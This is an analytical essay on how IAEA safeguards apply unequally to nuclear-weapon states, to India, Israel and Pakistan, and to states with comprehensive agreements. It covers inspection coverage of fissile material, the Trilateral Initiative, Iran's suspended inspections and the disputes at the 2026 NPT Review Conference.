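The fall in the United States is easier to document. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, licenses more than 250 facilities that are eligible for inspection. The IAEA inspected thirteen of them at various times between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects to dilute highly enriched uranium. Another NRC page gives the number inspected since 1980 as twelve. Either way, about 95 per cent of the eligible licensed facilities have never had an IAEA inspection. At the end of 2020, four more facilities were sending in reports without routine inspections.

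The only American facility still selected in 2024 is a government-owned plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, a former centre of weapons production.

The IAEA again applied safeguards in all five states in 2025. Its detailed report for that year went to the board in June 2026 and is confidential. *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) records a request to publish the shorter safeguards statement and the background to it.

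### Are the inspections only symbolic?

Critics often call these inspections symbolic. Von Baeckmann accepted much of the criticism, even though he worked for the inspectorate. He wrote that safeguards in nuclear-weapon states do not contribute directly to non-proliferation. They cover only a small fraction of each country's material, and the government can withdraw even that by sending a notice. He still thought the safeguards were worth the money, because they had persuaded other countries to accept safeguards and had helped the IAEA improve its methods.

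The first of these benefits is real, but the inspections contributed little to it. West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, before inspectors had visited any plant under the offers. The British agreement entered into force only in 1978, and the American one in 1980. West Germany and Japan joined partly because of a promise by Britain and the United States, and the later inspections showed that the promise had been kept.

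The additional protocol followed a similar course. During the negotiations in the 1990s, many countries urged the United States to accept the new measures too, and it agreed. It signed its protocol in June 1998, and by the end of March 2002 about 60 other states had signed theirs. The American protocol did not take effect for another seven years.

The inspections came close to making commercial competition fair among fuel manufacturers, since every commercial American plant making power-reactor fuel had been selected for inspection or reporting by the end of 1984. They still make competition somewhat fairer in enrichment. Urenco runs enrichment plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and the IAEA inspects in all three countries. If it inspected only the German and Dutch plants, Urenco would have a reason to put its most sensitive work in Britain. The offers have done much less to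 make competition fair among power-reactor operators. A German operator had to accept inspectors every year, while almost no American operator was ever inspected.

The technical benefits are easier to demonstrate. At the British enrichment plant, the IAEA developed a way to measure the uranium gas inside pipes and tell whether highly enriched uranium was absent. Inspectors could apply what they learned there to enrichment plants in countries that had promised not to make nuclear weapons. The agency also gained experience in accounting for very large stocks of nuclear material and used some of the inspections to train new staff.

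But the IAEA could have learned many of these things in Germany, Japan or the Netherlands, which also have enrichment plants. A nuclear-weapon state is a convenient place to test new methods because a mistake there is less serious. Britain already has nuclear weapons, so if a trial camera fails at a British plant, nobody will suspect the country of secretly developing them.

Checks on nuclear trade do more to prevent proliferation than von Baeckmann's concession suggests. If Japan reported sending 50 tonnes of spent fuel to France for reprocessing, inspectors in Japan could see that the fuel had gone, but they would also need to know that all of it had arrived. If France recorded receiving only 49 tonnes, they would know to look for the missing tonne. Nuclear-weapon states report such transfers to the IAEA under separate voluntary commitments. China made its commitment in November 1991, according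 to the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of exports and imports of nuclear material* (1991).

Inspections make these reports more reliable, especially at plants that handle foreign material. British stores, for instance, hold more than 20 tonnes of plutonium belonging to Japanese companies. But most of the benefit comes from the reports, which a country could send without letting inspectors in.

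The inspections can therefore fairly be called symbolic in their effect on the five states' weapons programmes. The word is less fair to the policy as a whole, because the 1967 promise helped to bring Germany and Japan under comprehensive safeguards. The states that made the promise gave up little, which may explain why they were willing to make it.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Von Baeckmann thought safeguards in nuclear-weapon states would matter more once they began to disarm. Inspectors could then verify that civilian material was not going into weapons, and that material taken from old weapons stayed out of new ones.

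In September 1993, President Bill Clinton offered to put plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the US military no longer needed under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors began checking uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington state, two sites built for the weapons programme. But these inspections took place largely under the existing voluntary offer agreement, so the United States kept its right to withdraw the material from safeguards. Inspectors also could not measure classified weapon parts in the usual way, because detailed readings can reveal how a bomb works.

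In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to solve these two problems. Their lawyers drafted a model agreement without the usual right of withdrawal. A government that submitted material from its weapons programme would have to keep it under IAEA verification until the material was no longer usable in weapons.

The technical problem was harder. Both countries wanted to submit plutonium while some of it was still in secret shapes and compositions. The IAEA, for its part, could not certify a sealed container on trust. The engineers' solution was to let the instruments see more than the inspectors:

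1. The host country puts a closed container into a shielded measuring system.
2. Detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons that come from it.
3. A computer uses the readings to check whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapon-grade and whether there is more than an agreed minimum amount.
4. The inspectors see only a green or red light for each question. The system discards the detailed readings.
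5. If the container passes, inspectors seal it and use seals and cameras to track it in storage.

The equipment that keeps the readings from the inspectors is called an information barrier. The host country must be sure that the machine cannot leak secrets, while the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged it to pass every item. One way to reassure the inspectors is to test the machine on unclassified plutonium samples, including some that should fail. These tests do not prove that the machine will behave the same way with a real weapon part, so both sides also need to examine the hardware and software before use.

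A green light would have shown that a container held at least a certain amount of weapon-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a dismantled warhead. It also would not have shown how much the country had kept back.

The three parties declared their work complete in September 2002. They had a draft agreement and had shown that the measurements were feasible in principle, but neither government signed it. The project had begun under Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, their successors showed less interest in it, and neither country was obliged to continue.

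In a related agreement in 2000, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for more than 4,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure, and planned to have the IAEA verify the disposal. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and formally abandoned it in 2025. The American plutonium at Savannah River remains under the voluntary offer agreement, so the United States can still withdraw it from safeguards after giving notice.

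### South Africa's complaint

NPT members agreed at a 2010 conference to develop legally binding arrangements to ensure that surplus weapons material never returned to military use. South Africa (2026) told another NPT conference on 5 May 2026 that there had been little progress. It also said it was "concerned about any withdrawals" from selected facilities and called on the nuclear-weapon states to refrain from them. It had made the same complaint in 2022.

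South Africa accepted that the agreements allow withdrawals but objected to states using that right. It did not name a country or give an example of material that had gone back into weapons. Its argument carries some weight because South Africa had itself built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then joined the NPT in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which put all its remaining nuclear material under permanent safeguards.

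Britain has partly done what South Africa wants. In 1998 it announced that it would no longer withdraw material from safeguards for use in weapons. It would withdraw only small quantities unsuitable for nuclear explosives, and would publish the details. But this is a statement of policy, so a future British government could reverse it without changing the agreement with the IAEA.

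## What the IAEA's yearly conclusions cover and leave out

A nuclear-weapon state can give notice, move plutonium from an inspected store to a weapons plant and still get a clean finding from the IAEA for that year. Pakistan can also get a clean finding, however much plutonium it makes at Khushab. Both findings would be accurate, because the IAEA words each one to cover only what the state's agreement allows inspectors to check.

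### The findings for 2025

The table, based on a summary by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, groups the IAEA's findings for the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2025.

| Finding | States | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 | Comprehensive, with an additional protocol |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 95 | Comprehensive, 63 with an additional protocol and 32 without |
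| Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 | Item-specific |
| Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows | 5 | Voluntary offer |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities at some facilities, with no conclusion for others | 1 (Iran) | Comprehensive, without an additional protocol |
| No conclusion | 11 | Comprehensive, with an outdated protocol for states with little nuclear material |

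Outside the 190, the IAEA also drew no conclusion for North Korea or for the three NPT members that had no safeguards agreement in force.

### "All" and "declared"

The broader conclusion is the IAEA's finding that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities. It is the only one of the yearly conclusions that covers both declared and undeclared material. To reach it, the IAEA must have found no sign of diversion, of secret production or processing at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country.

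According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), analysts compare a state's declarations with inspection results and outside information, such as public sources and tips from third parties. They must deal with every discrepancy before drawing the conclusion. Only states with an additional protocol can qualify for it. Japan has qualified every year since 2003, and Morocco qualified for the first time for 2024.

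States with the broader conclusion can usually expect fewer inspections at their declared plants, because the IAEA is less worried that an undeclared plant could process diverted material. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA applied this lighter regime in 71 of the 75 such states in 2024.

The IAEA infers even the broader conclusion from a lack of evidence. If inspectors, satellites and informants had all missed a secret enrichment plant, the IAEA would have found "no indication" of it. The conclusion is more reliable for a country where inspectors have had wide access for twenty years than for one where they have just finished their first evaluation, but the IAEA words it the same way for both.

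Some states receive only the weaker finding that declared material remained in peaceful activities, for reasons that differ from state to state. In the 63 of these states that have an additional protocol, the IAEA has not finished checking for undeclared activities, which need not mean that it suspects any. The EU said in June 2026 that the IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control had kept inspectors from verifying some of its material.

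In the 32 states without an additional protocol, the IAEA would report signs of a secret nuclear plant if it found any, but it accepts that it cannot give credible assurance that there is none.

The IAEA can reach the weaker finding even when it thinks a state has failed to declare a nuclear facility, because the finding covers only declared material. For 2023, it concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. In the same document, it repeated its view that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in 2007 was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

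### When the IAEA draws no conclusion

Eleven states with comprehensive agreements got no conclusion for 2025, mainly because they have the original version of the small quantities protocol, a 1974 text that exempts countries with little or no nuclear material from most of the usual procedures. It does not require a state to give the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material, and it suspends the agency's right to inspect. The IAEA's board approved a stricter version in 2005, but each state has to agree to the change.

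The IAEA nevertheless gave these states clean findings for years. For 2023 it concluded that declared material had remained in peaceful use in all 45 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol, including those with the original small quantities text. The next year it stopped drawing this conclusion for states with the original text, and 15 states lost their conclusions, as the IAEA reported. The agency had decided that it could no longer vouch for countries where it had so little right to check, even though they had not become more suspicious.

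Iran's missing conclusion is much more serious because it concerns highly enriched uranium that inspectors have been unable to verify since military attacks in June 2025. An IAEA (2026) report on Iran records a warning that, without new reports and access, the agency could not conclude that there had been no diversion. To reach that conclusion, the agency therefore needs recent checks as well as no signs of diversion. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, according to an IAEA (2025) report.

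### The wording for the eight states with partial agreements

In India, Israel and Pakistan, inspectors check whether listed material has been diverted and whether listed plants or other items have been misused, for example by putting unrecorded uranium into an inspected reactor to make plutonium. If they find no sign of either, the IAEA concludes that everything "to which safeguards had been applied" stayed in peaceful use.

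This finding differs from the one about declared material because a state with a comprehensive agreement has to declare all its peaceful nuclear material, so an undeclared stock would normally be a violation. Suppose inspectors learned that a government had 100 kg of separated plutonium it had never told them about. In Japan, this would be evidence of undeclared material, and the IAEA could not repeat its broader conclusion until Japan had explained it. In Pakistan, it would not affect the finding unless the plutonium had come from something under safeguards.

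Pakistan can therefore receive a clean finding while its arsenal grows. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), reports that Pakistan is still making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. According to The News, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects Pakistan's arsenal and stockpile of this material to keep growing over the next decade.

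The IAEA's finding gives reasonable assurance that Pakistan has not taken spent fuel from its inspected power reactors, but no assurance that Pakistan's nuclear programme as a whole is peaceful.

For the five nuclear-weapon states, if inspectors find no sign of undeclared withdrawal, the IAEA concludes that the nuclear material in selected facilities either stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". The finding is therefore the same whether or not a government has properly withdrawn plutonium for weapons. The IAEA also publishes one finding for all five states together, so readers cannot tell which of them, if any, withdrew material.

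### How much weapons material there is, and who checks it

IPFM's estimates help measure what these findings leave out. The estimates cover highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor and plutonium already separated from spent fuel, the two materials that a state could put into a bomb without first enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The table shows the estimates for the start of 2025. The nine nuclear-armed states are the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

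| Tonnes | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 1,240 | 570 | 1,810 |
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 | 1,240 |
| Owned by the nine nuclear-armed states | 1,236 | 523 | 1,759 |
| Under IAEA safeguards | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Under other international monitoring | 4 | 114 | 118 |
| Share under IAEA safeguards | 0.3% | 9% | 3% |

The nine nuclear-armed states own about 97 per cent of the material. They physically hold even more, because Britain and France store some of other countries' plutonium. Britain has 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium, including 21.7 tonnes that belong to Japan, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

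Of the 54 tonnes under IAEA safeguards, 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 47 tonnes of plutonium belong to countries without nuclear weapons. The rest is about 3 tonnes of American plutonium and 0.4 tonnes of Indian plutonium. By this count, the IAEA checks all the material that countries without nuclear weapons own, but only 0.2 per cent of what the nuclear-armed states own.

Of the 118 tonnes under other monitoring, 103 tonnes are French civilian material that Euratom inspects. The other 15 tonnes are Russian plutonium that the United States has the right to monitor under a 1997 agreement, although IPFM doubts that American inspectors still visit.

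The IAEA's share is higher for plutonium because much of the world's separated plutonium comes from civilian power programmes. About 430 of the 570 tonnes are not available for weapons, either because civilian programmes produced them or because governments have promised not to use them in bombs. IPFM counts about 265 of those 430 tonnes as having no international monitoring, so other countries have to rely on the owners' assurances.

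Governments can change their plans for such material. In May 2025 the United States cancelled a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium, and offered the plutonium to industry instead. France now says it will, if necessary, build new weapons from material it recovered when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s.

### How far to trust the 3 per cent

The 3 per cent figure is probably too low, mainly because of Britain. IPFM counts none of Britain's own 116.8 tonnes of civilian plutonium as under international safeguards. But the IAEA has selected two stores for safeguards at Sellafield, the site in north-west England where Britain keeps most of its plutonium. The agency has also selected the French reprocessing plant at La Hague, so it probably safeguards some of the plutonium that IPFM lists only under Euratom.

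If the IAEA safeguarded all British and French civilian plutonium, its total would rise from 54 tonnes to an upper limit of about 270 tonnes, or 15 per cent of the world stock. Adding the French uranium under Euratom and the Russian plutonium under the 1997 agreement would bring the total under any kind of international monitoring to 289 tonnes, or 16 per cent.

The world total is uncertain too. According to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*, the figures for American and British weapons material come from official data, and most figures for civilian plutonium come from declarations to the IAEA. The rest are outside estimates, "often with large uncertainties". The uncertainty about Russia's highly enriched uranium matters most because the stock is so large. China last declared its civilian plutonium for 2016, when it had 40.9 kg. Two IPFM summaries also differ slightly, giving 565 and 570 tonnes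 of separated plutonium worldwide.

Even with errors of this size, more than four-fifths of the material would be outside any international monitoring. If the world had 200 tonnes less highly enriched uranium than IPFM thinks, the most generous estimate of the monitored share would rise only from 16 to 18 per cent.

### Counting states and counting tonnes

In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182, or 96 per cent, had comprehensive agreements. But it covers between 3 and 15 per cent of weapon-usable material by weight.

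Counting states shows how many governments have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let inspectors check. It is the more useful measure for judging whether more countries are likely to get the bomb. But it gives Palau the same weight as Japan, and most states with comprehensive agreements have very little to inspect. According to the IAEA, 99 of them had small quantities protocols in June 2025. A stricter count of only the states with the broader conclusion would reduce the share from 96 per cent to 39 per cent.

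The IAEA reports that its inspectors worked at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations in 2024. That figure measures the agency's workload and does not show how many plants it left out. More than half of the world's roughly 440 power reactors are in the five nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA had selected only one for inspection.

Counting tonnes shows how much of the material that could go straight into bombs is under inspection. It is the better measure of whether safeguards limit existing arsenals, which they hardly do, but it is a poor measure of the danger of a new nuclear-armed state. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. That is about 0.002 per cent of the world's highly enriched uranium by weight, so a theft that gave a new country its first weapon would be too small to show up in the total.

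This measure also leaves out plutonium still in spent fuel, which is most of Japan's plutonium and all of the plutonium that Pakistan's inspected power reactors have made. Inspectors spend much of their time making sure this fuel stays where it is. The IAEA's share is small partly because countries under comprehensive safeguards have accumulated little weapon-usable material, while the United States and the Soviet Union made huge amounts during the Cold War.

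If Russia put 300 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme under permanent IAEA safeguards, the share of weapon-usable material covered would rise by about 17 percentage points, but the share of states with comprehensive agreements would stay at 96 per cent.

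## State consent as the limit on inspection, and the charge of discrimination

The standard explanation for unequal safeguards is that the IAEA can inspect only with a state's consent. The agency has no power of its own to force inspections, each agreement limits what inspectors may see, and they need another agreement to see more. Most of the world's uninspected weapons material belongs to governments that have never agreed to let the IAEA inspect it.

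This is nearly right as a summary of the law. But in practice, the IAEA has sometimes changed how it inspects without asking for new consent, and has sometimes lost access that a state had already granted.

### What the IAEA can do without a new agreement

After missing Iraq's weapons programme, the IAEA had to work out how far its existing powers went. Its staff divided their proposed reforms by whether comprehensive agreements already allowed them. In 1995 the board let staff start on those that were allowed, such as wiping surfaces in inspected plants to look for traces of undeclared enrichment. The rest, including access to other buildings on nuclear sites, went into the additional protocol of 1997, which each state has to accept separately.

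Comprehensive agreements also let the IAEA ask for a special inspection at an undeclared site if the information a state provides is inconsistent. In February 1993 the agency demanded such an inspection of two sites in North Korea that seemed to hold waste from plutonium production. Samples might have shown how much plutonium the country had actually made. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which only urged it to comply. North Korea had accepted the possibility of special inspections when its agreement took effect a year earlier, so the IAEA did not need new consent, but its inspectors still could not enter the sites unless North Korea let them in.

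Other powers depend on technical arrangements attached to each agreement. These originally required a state to describe a new plant about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the board asked for the information as soon as a government decided to build, but the change needed each state's consent. Iran accepted it but stopped applying it in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report on Iran, the rule still binds Iran, which is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply it.

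Early notice would have helped at Isfahan. Iran first told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant there in June 2025, and inspectors had to cancel their visit because Israel began bombing Iran on the day it was due. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

The IAEA has more freedom in how it uses the access it already has. It once planned inspections mainly by type of plant, so two countries with similar reactors got similar visits. During the 2000s it gradually began to plan around each country's possible routes to a bomb, without asking governments to sign anything. It calls this approach the state-level concept.

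In 2012 the IAEA proposed extending the method to every state, and Russia led the objections. Critics feared that the agency's staff would decide which countries deserved suspicion, perhaps using intelligence from those countries' rivals. They also complained that the board had never approved the idea. The Director General explained it in two long papers, and in 2014 the General Conference recorded his assurances that the method created no new rights or obligations and would stay within each state's agreement.

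Many governments remain wary. *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT, repeats a later conference resolution on planning inspections for a particular state. The resolution calls for "close consultation" with the state and for the state's agreement on the practical arrangements for any new measures in the field.

State consent therefore limits what the IAEA can inspect, but its staff have some choice within that limit. This choice matters most where a state has consented to broad inspection. In Brazil, which has a comprehensive agreement, inspectors can shift their effort from reactors to the enrichment plant. They cannot choose to inspect Khushab, because Pakistan has not consented to inspections there.

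### The inspections imposed on Iraq

The Security Council can require a country to accept inspectors, and it did so in April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. In Resolution 687, the Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material, hand it over to the IAEA and admit inspectors to undeclared sites as well as declared ones. Iraq accepted in writing because the formal ceasefire depended on it.

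Every member of the United Nations promises in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so a defender of the consent argument could say that Iraq had agreed to inspection in advance. But consent of that kind does not limit inspection, because Iraq could not choose which sites to list or when the inspections would end.

Even a binding order did not guarantee access. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi forces held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found documents about the weapons programme. Iraq gave way under threat of further military action, and by early 1994 the IAEA had removed all the weapons-usable material that it knew of. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return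 until November 2002.

Inspection without consent worked in Iraq, but it required a military defeat, severe sanctions and agreement among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Council has not imposed nuclear inspections on this scale anywhere else.

### Iran after the attacks of June 2025

Iran's case is different because its government had already consented. Its comprehensive agreement has been in force since 1974.

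| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites; the IAEA stops its work and later withdraws its inspectors |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran enacts a law suspending cooperation |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The IAEA's board demands information on Iran's uranium; Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
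| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again; the IAEA stops its work |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspectors return, but only to the Bushehr power station |
| 12–15 September 2026 | Inspectors visit Bushehr again |

The IAEA itself stopped the inspections both times because of the bombing, and Iran then kept most of them from resuming. In November 2025, Iran's ambassador to the agency told the board that inspectors had been to every facility the attacks had spared (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). But since the second round of attacks, inspectors have seen only Bushehr.

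The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances. The EU (2025) agreed, noting that a national law can create duties inside a country but not for the agency. Iran replied in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

The IAEA has the better legal case. Iran can leave the NPT on three months' notice, which would end its safeguards agreement, but it has chosen to stay. Iran's practical argument is reasonable for tunnels full of rubble and possibly contaminated plants. It is much weaker for the ten declared facilities outside Bushehr that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged. Inspectors could not visit those in the spring of 2026 either. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported for Reuters that in November the United States, Britain,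 France and Germany told the IAEA's board there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of even the bombed plants.

The legal argument has not helped the IAEA find the uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is more than ten times the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb. In early 2026, satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this material. The IAEA can buy such images without anyone's permission, but it cannot use them to count the containers or measure what is inside them.

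Iran also has a security reason to withhold information, largely separate from the law. Accepting inspections means telling foreigners where its nuclear material is. In November, Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect the information it held. A government whose declared plants have been bombed may well hesitate to declare another. That does not excuse Iran's breach, but it suggests that military attacks can weaken a government's existing consent to inspections.

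### Referral to the Security Council and the veto

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out what happens when a state breaks its agreement. Inspectors report the breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the board. The board formally finds that the state is in breach, calls on it to remedy the breach, and reports the case to the Security Council. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the board can take these steps together or one at a time.

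The board has to report every such case. By 2022 there had been six, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six countries had comprehensive agreements, which impose more obligations than narrower ones and so can be breached in more ways.

In Iran's latest case, the board found a breach on 12 June 2025, mainly because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. It did not report the finding to the Council until 9 September 2026, by a vote of 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Murphy (2026) in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

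Russia and China can also block any new sanctions. When the board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, they let the Council order Iran to stop enriching uranium and impose sanctions when it refused. In 2026 they joined Iran in a statement that the new referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council met to discuss the case on 27 October, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

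The five nuclear-weapon states are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which protects them in two ways. Their safeguards agreements allow them to do most of what would be a breach in Japan. If one of them did break its agreement, the IAEA's board could report it by majority vote, since no country has a veto on the board. But the accused state could then veto any penalty in the Security Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement.

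A veto can protect a country's partners too. Russia and China used their vetoes on 17 September 2026 to stop a panel of experts from monitoring the sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the Security Council's 15 members voted for the panel, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia had ended a similar panel on North Korea in 2024.

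Those sanctions were in force only because the permanent members had agreed to a way around the veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, old sanctions on Iran would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in September 2025, and Russia and China could not stop it. But the deal did not remove the veto over enforcement. The Council never approved the members of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions, and a year later the two vetoes ended the panel.

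### The charge of discrimination

The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT objects to demands for ever more inspection of countries that "have renounced the nuclear-weapon option". It wants the nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, and India, Pakistan and Israel to join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. It also insists that voluntary measures must not become legal obligations. Those measures would include the additional protocol for any state that has not accepted one.

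Brazil, which is only an observer in the Non-Aligned Movement, links the additional protocol to disarmament. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, it refused to accept further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on giving up their weapons. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering its uranium enrichment plant, but no additional protocol.

Attacks on its inspected nuclear sites have sharpened Iran's complaint. Najafi protested that "the very depository of the NPT" had attacked them. He meant the United States, one of three governments that hold the treaty's official documents. At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Iran and some other states stressed that two nuclear-armed countries had bombed the inspected plants of a country without nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor Israel has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and in 2024 the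 IAEA had only one facility under safeguards in each.

Iran also says that it gets more than its share of inspection. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, told the board that Iran had only 3 per cent of the world's nuclear facilities but in 2024 received more than 72 per cent of the verification work in states that had comprehensive agreements but no additional protocol. The comparison leaves out the main reason for this attention, which is that Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and such a stock needs frequent checks. Najafi added that Iran took up more than 56 per cent of the agency's whole verification budget, which is hard to believe because inspectors worked at over 1,300 sites that year.

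### The treaty's bargain

The usual reply to these complaints is that the non-nuclear-weapon states knew what they were signing. They accepted inspections and gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful technology and a promise in Article VI that the nuclear-weapon states would pursue disarmament. They also gained assurance that their neighbours were not building nuclear weapons. South Korea, for example, benefits from inspections in Japan regardless of how many plants the IAEA visits in Russia.

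This explains why the unequal rules are lawful and why so many governments accepted them. But it is a poor answer to Brazil's complaint that the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to disarm. Kimball (2026) argued in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five could credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament obligations. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving them without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

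### The cost and value of inspecting the five

Full inspection of civilian plants in the nuclear-weapon states would at least double the number of power reactors under safeguards, and inspectors would also have to cover more enrichment and reprocessing plants.

Extra inspections would cost little by the standards of the nuclear industry. The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on verification. The annual cost of doubling that would be about 4 per cent of the construction cost of Pakistan's new reactor at Chashma. But the agency's members have long resisted large budget increases. The non-aligned states themselves want the IAEA to respect the "differentiated nature" of members' financial obligations, under which poorer members pay less, so the nuclear-weapon states and other rich countries would have to pay for most of the extra inspections.

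A stronger objection is that the inspections would find little of use. The United States already has thousands of bombs, so it has no need to divert nuclear material from its power stations to make more.

But the non-aligned states want IAEA inspections to check that the nuclear-weapon states do not help others to get nuclear weapons or move more civilian material into their own weapons. They also want "baseline data" against which to measure disarmament. If the five had agreed to stop making weapons material or to reduce their stocks, inspections would be valuable because other countries would want to know whether they were doing so. Inspections would achieve little now largely because there is no such agreement. The nuclear-weapon states cannot fairly use that as a complete answer to countries whose main complaint is the lack of disarmament.

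### What unequal treatment has cost

About three-quarters of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had an additional protocol in force by the end of 2025, so unfairness probably does not strongly deter governments from accepting inspection. Many of the remaining states have hardly any nuclear material and may not have got round to adopting the protocol.

A few of the holdouts matter much more. Brazil gives disarmament as its reason. Egypt has long refused to take on more obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT. Iran applied a protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again under the 2015 deal, then stopped in February 2021. By then the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions, so Iran's decision was more a response to that dispute than to unequal safeguards.

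Brazil and Egypt belong to the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries that presses the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. The other four members, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, share their complaint about disarmament but have additional protocols in force. South Africa accepted its protocol even though it had given up its own bombs.

So the complaint of discrimination alone does not explain why a country refuses. Brazil has other reasons for caution. In 2004 it wanted to protect the design of its enrichment centrifuges, and it argued with the IAEA over screens that hid them from inspectors. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Egypt has a regional rival with nuclear weapons. Such governments might want to refuse anyway, and unequal treatment gives them a respectable argument for refusing and makes the refusal harder for other countries to criticise.

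Inequality may also have helped to keep the protocol optional. The first draft of the 2026 Review Conference's final document described a comprehensive agreement with an additional protocol as the "enhanced verification standard" for states that had both. Later drafts dropped this phrase. The last one called joining the protocol "the voluntary, sovereign decision of any State", though it still encouraged every state to join. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, a blog post by a former IAEA safeguards official, compares the drafts and calls the omission regrettable. The drafts do not show which governments wanted the phrase removed, or why.

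### The failed conference of 2026

The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The main dispute was over one sentence on Iran, not unequal safeguards. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, reported that the United States insisted on saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused to be named and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the document to a decision.

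Other disputes might have had the same result. Russia opposed passages on North Korea and on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station it occupies in Ukraine. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a modest agreement on how to run future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The conference does support part of the discrimination charge. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much, but they worked together to remove commitments to disarm and even mild requests for more openness about their arsenals. By the end, the only request left to them in the draft was for "constructive dialogue" that might help later talks.

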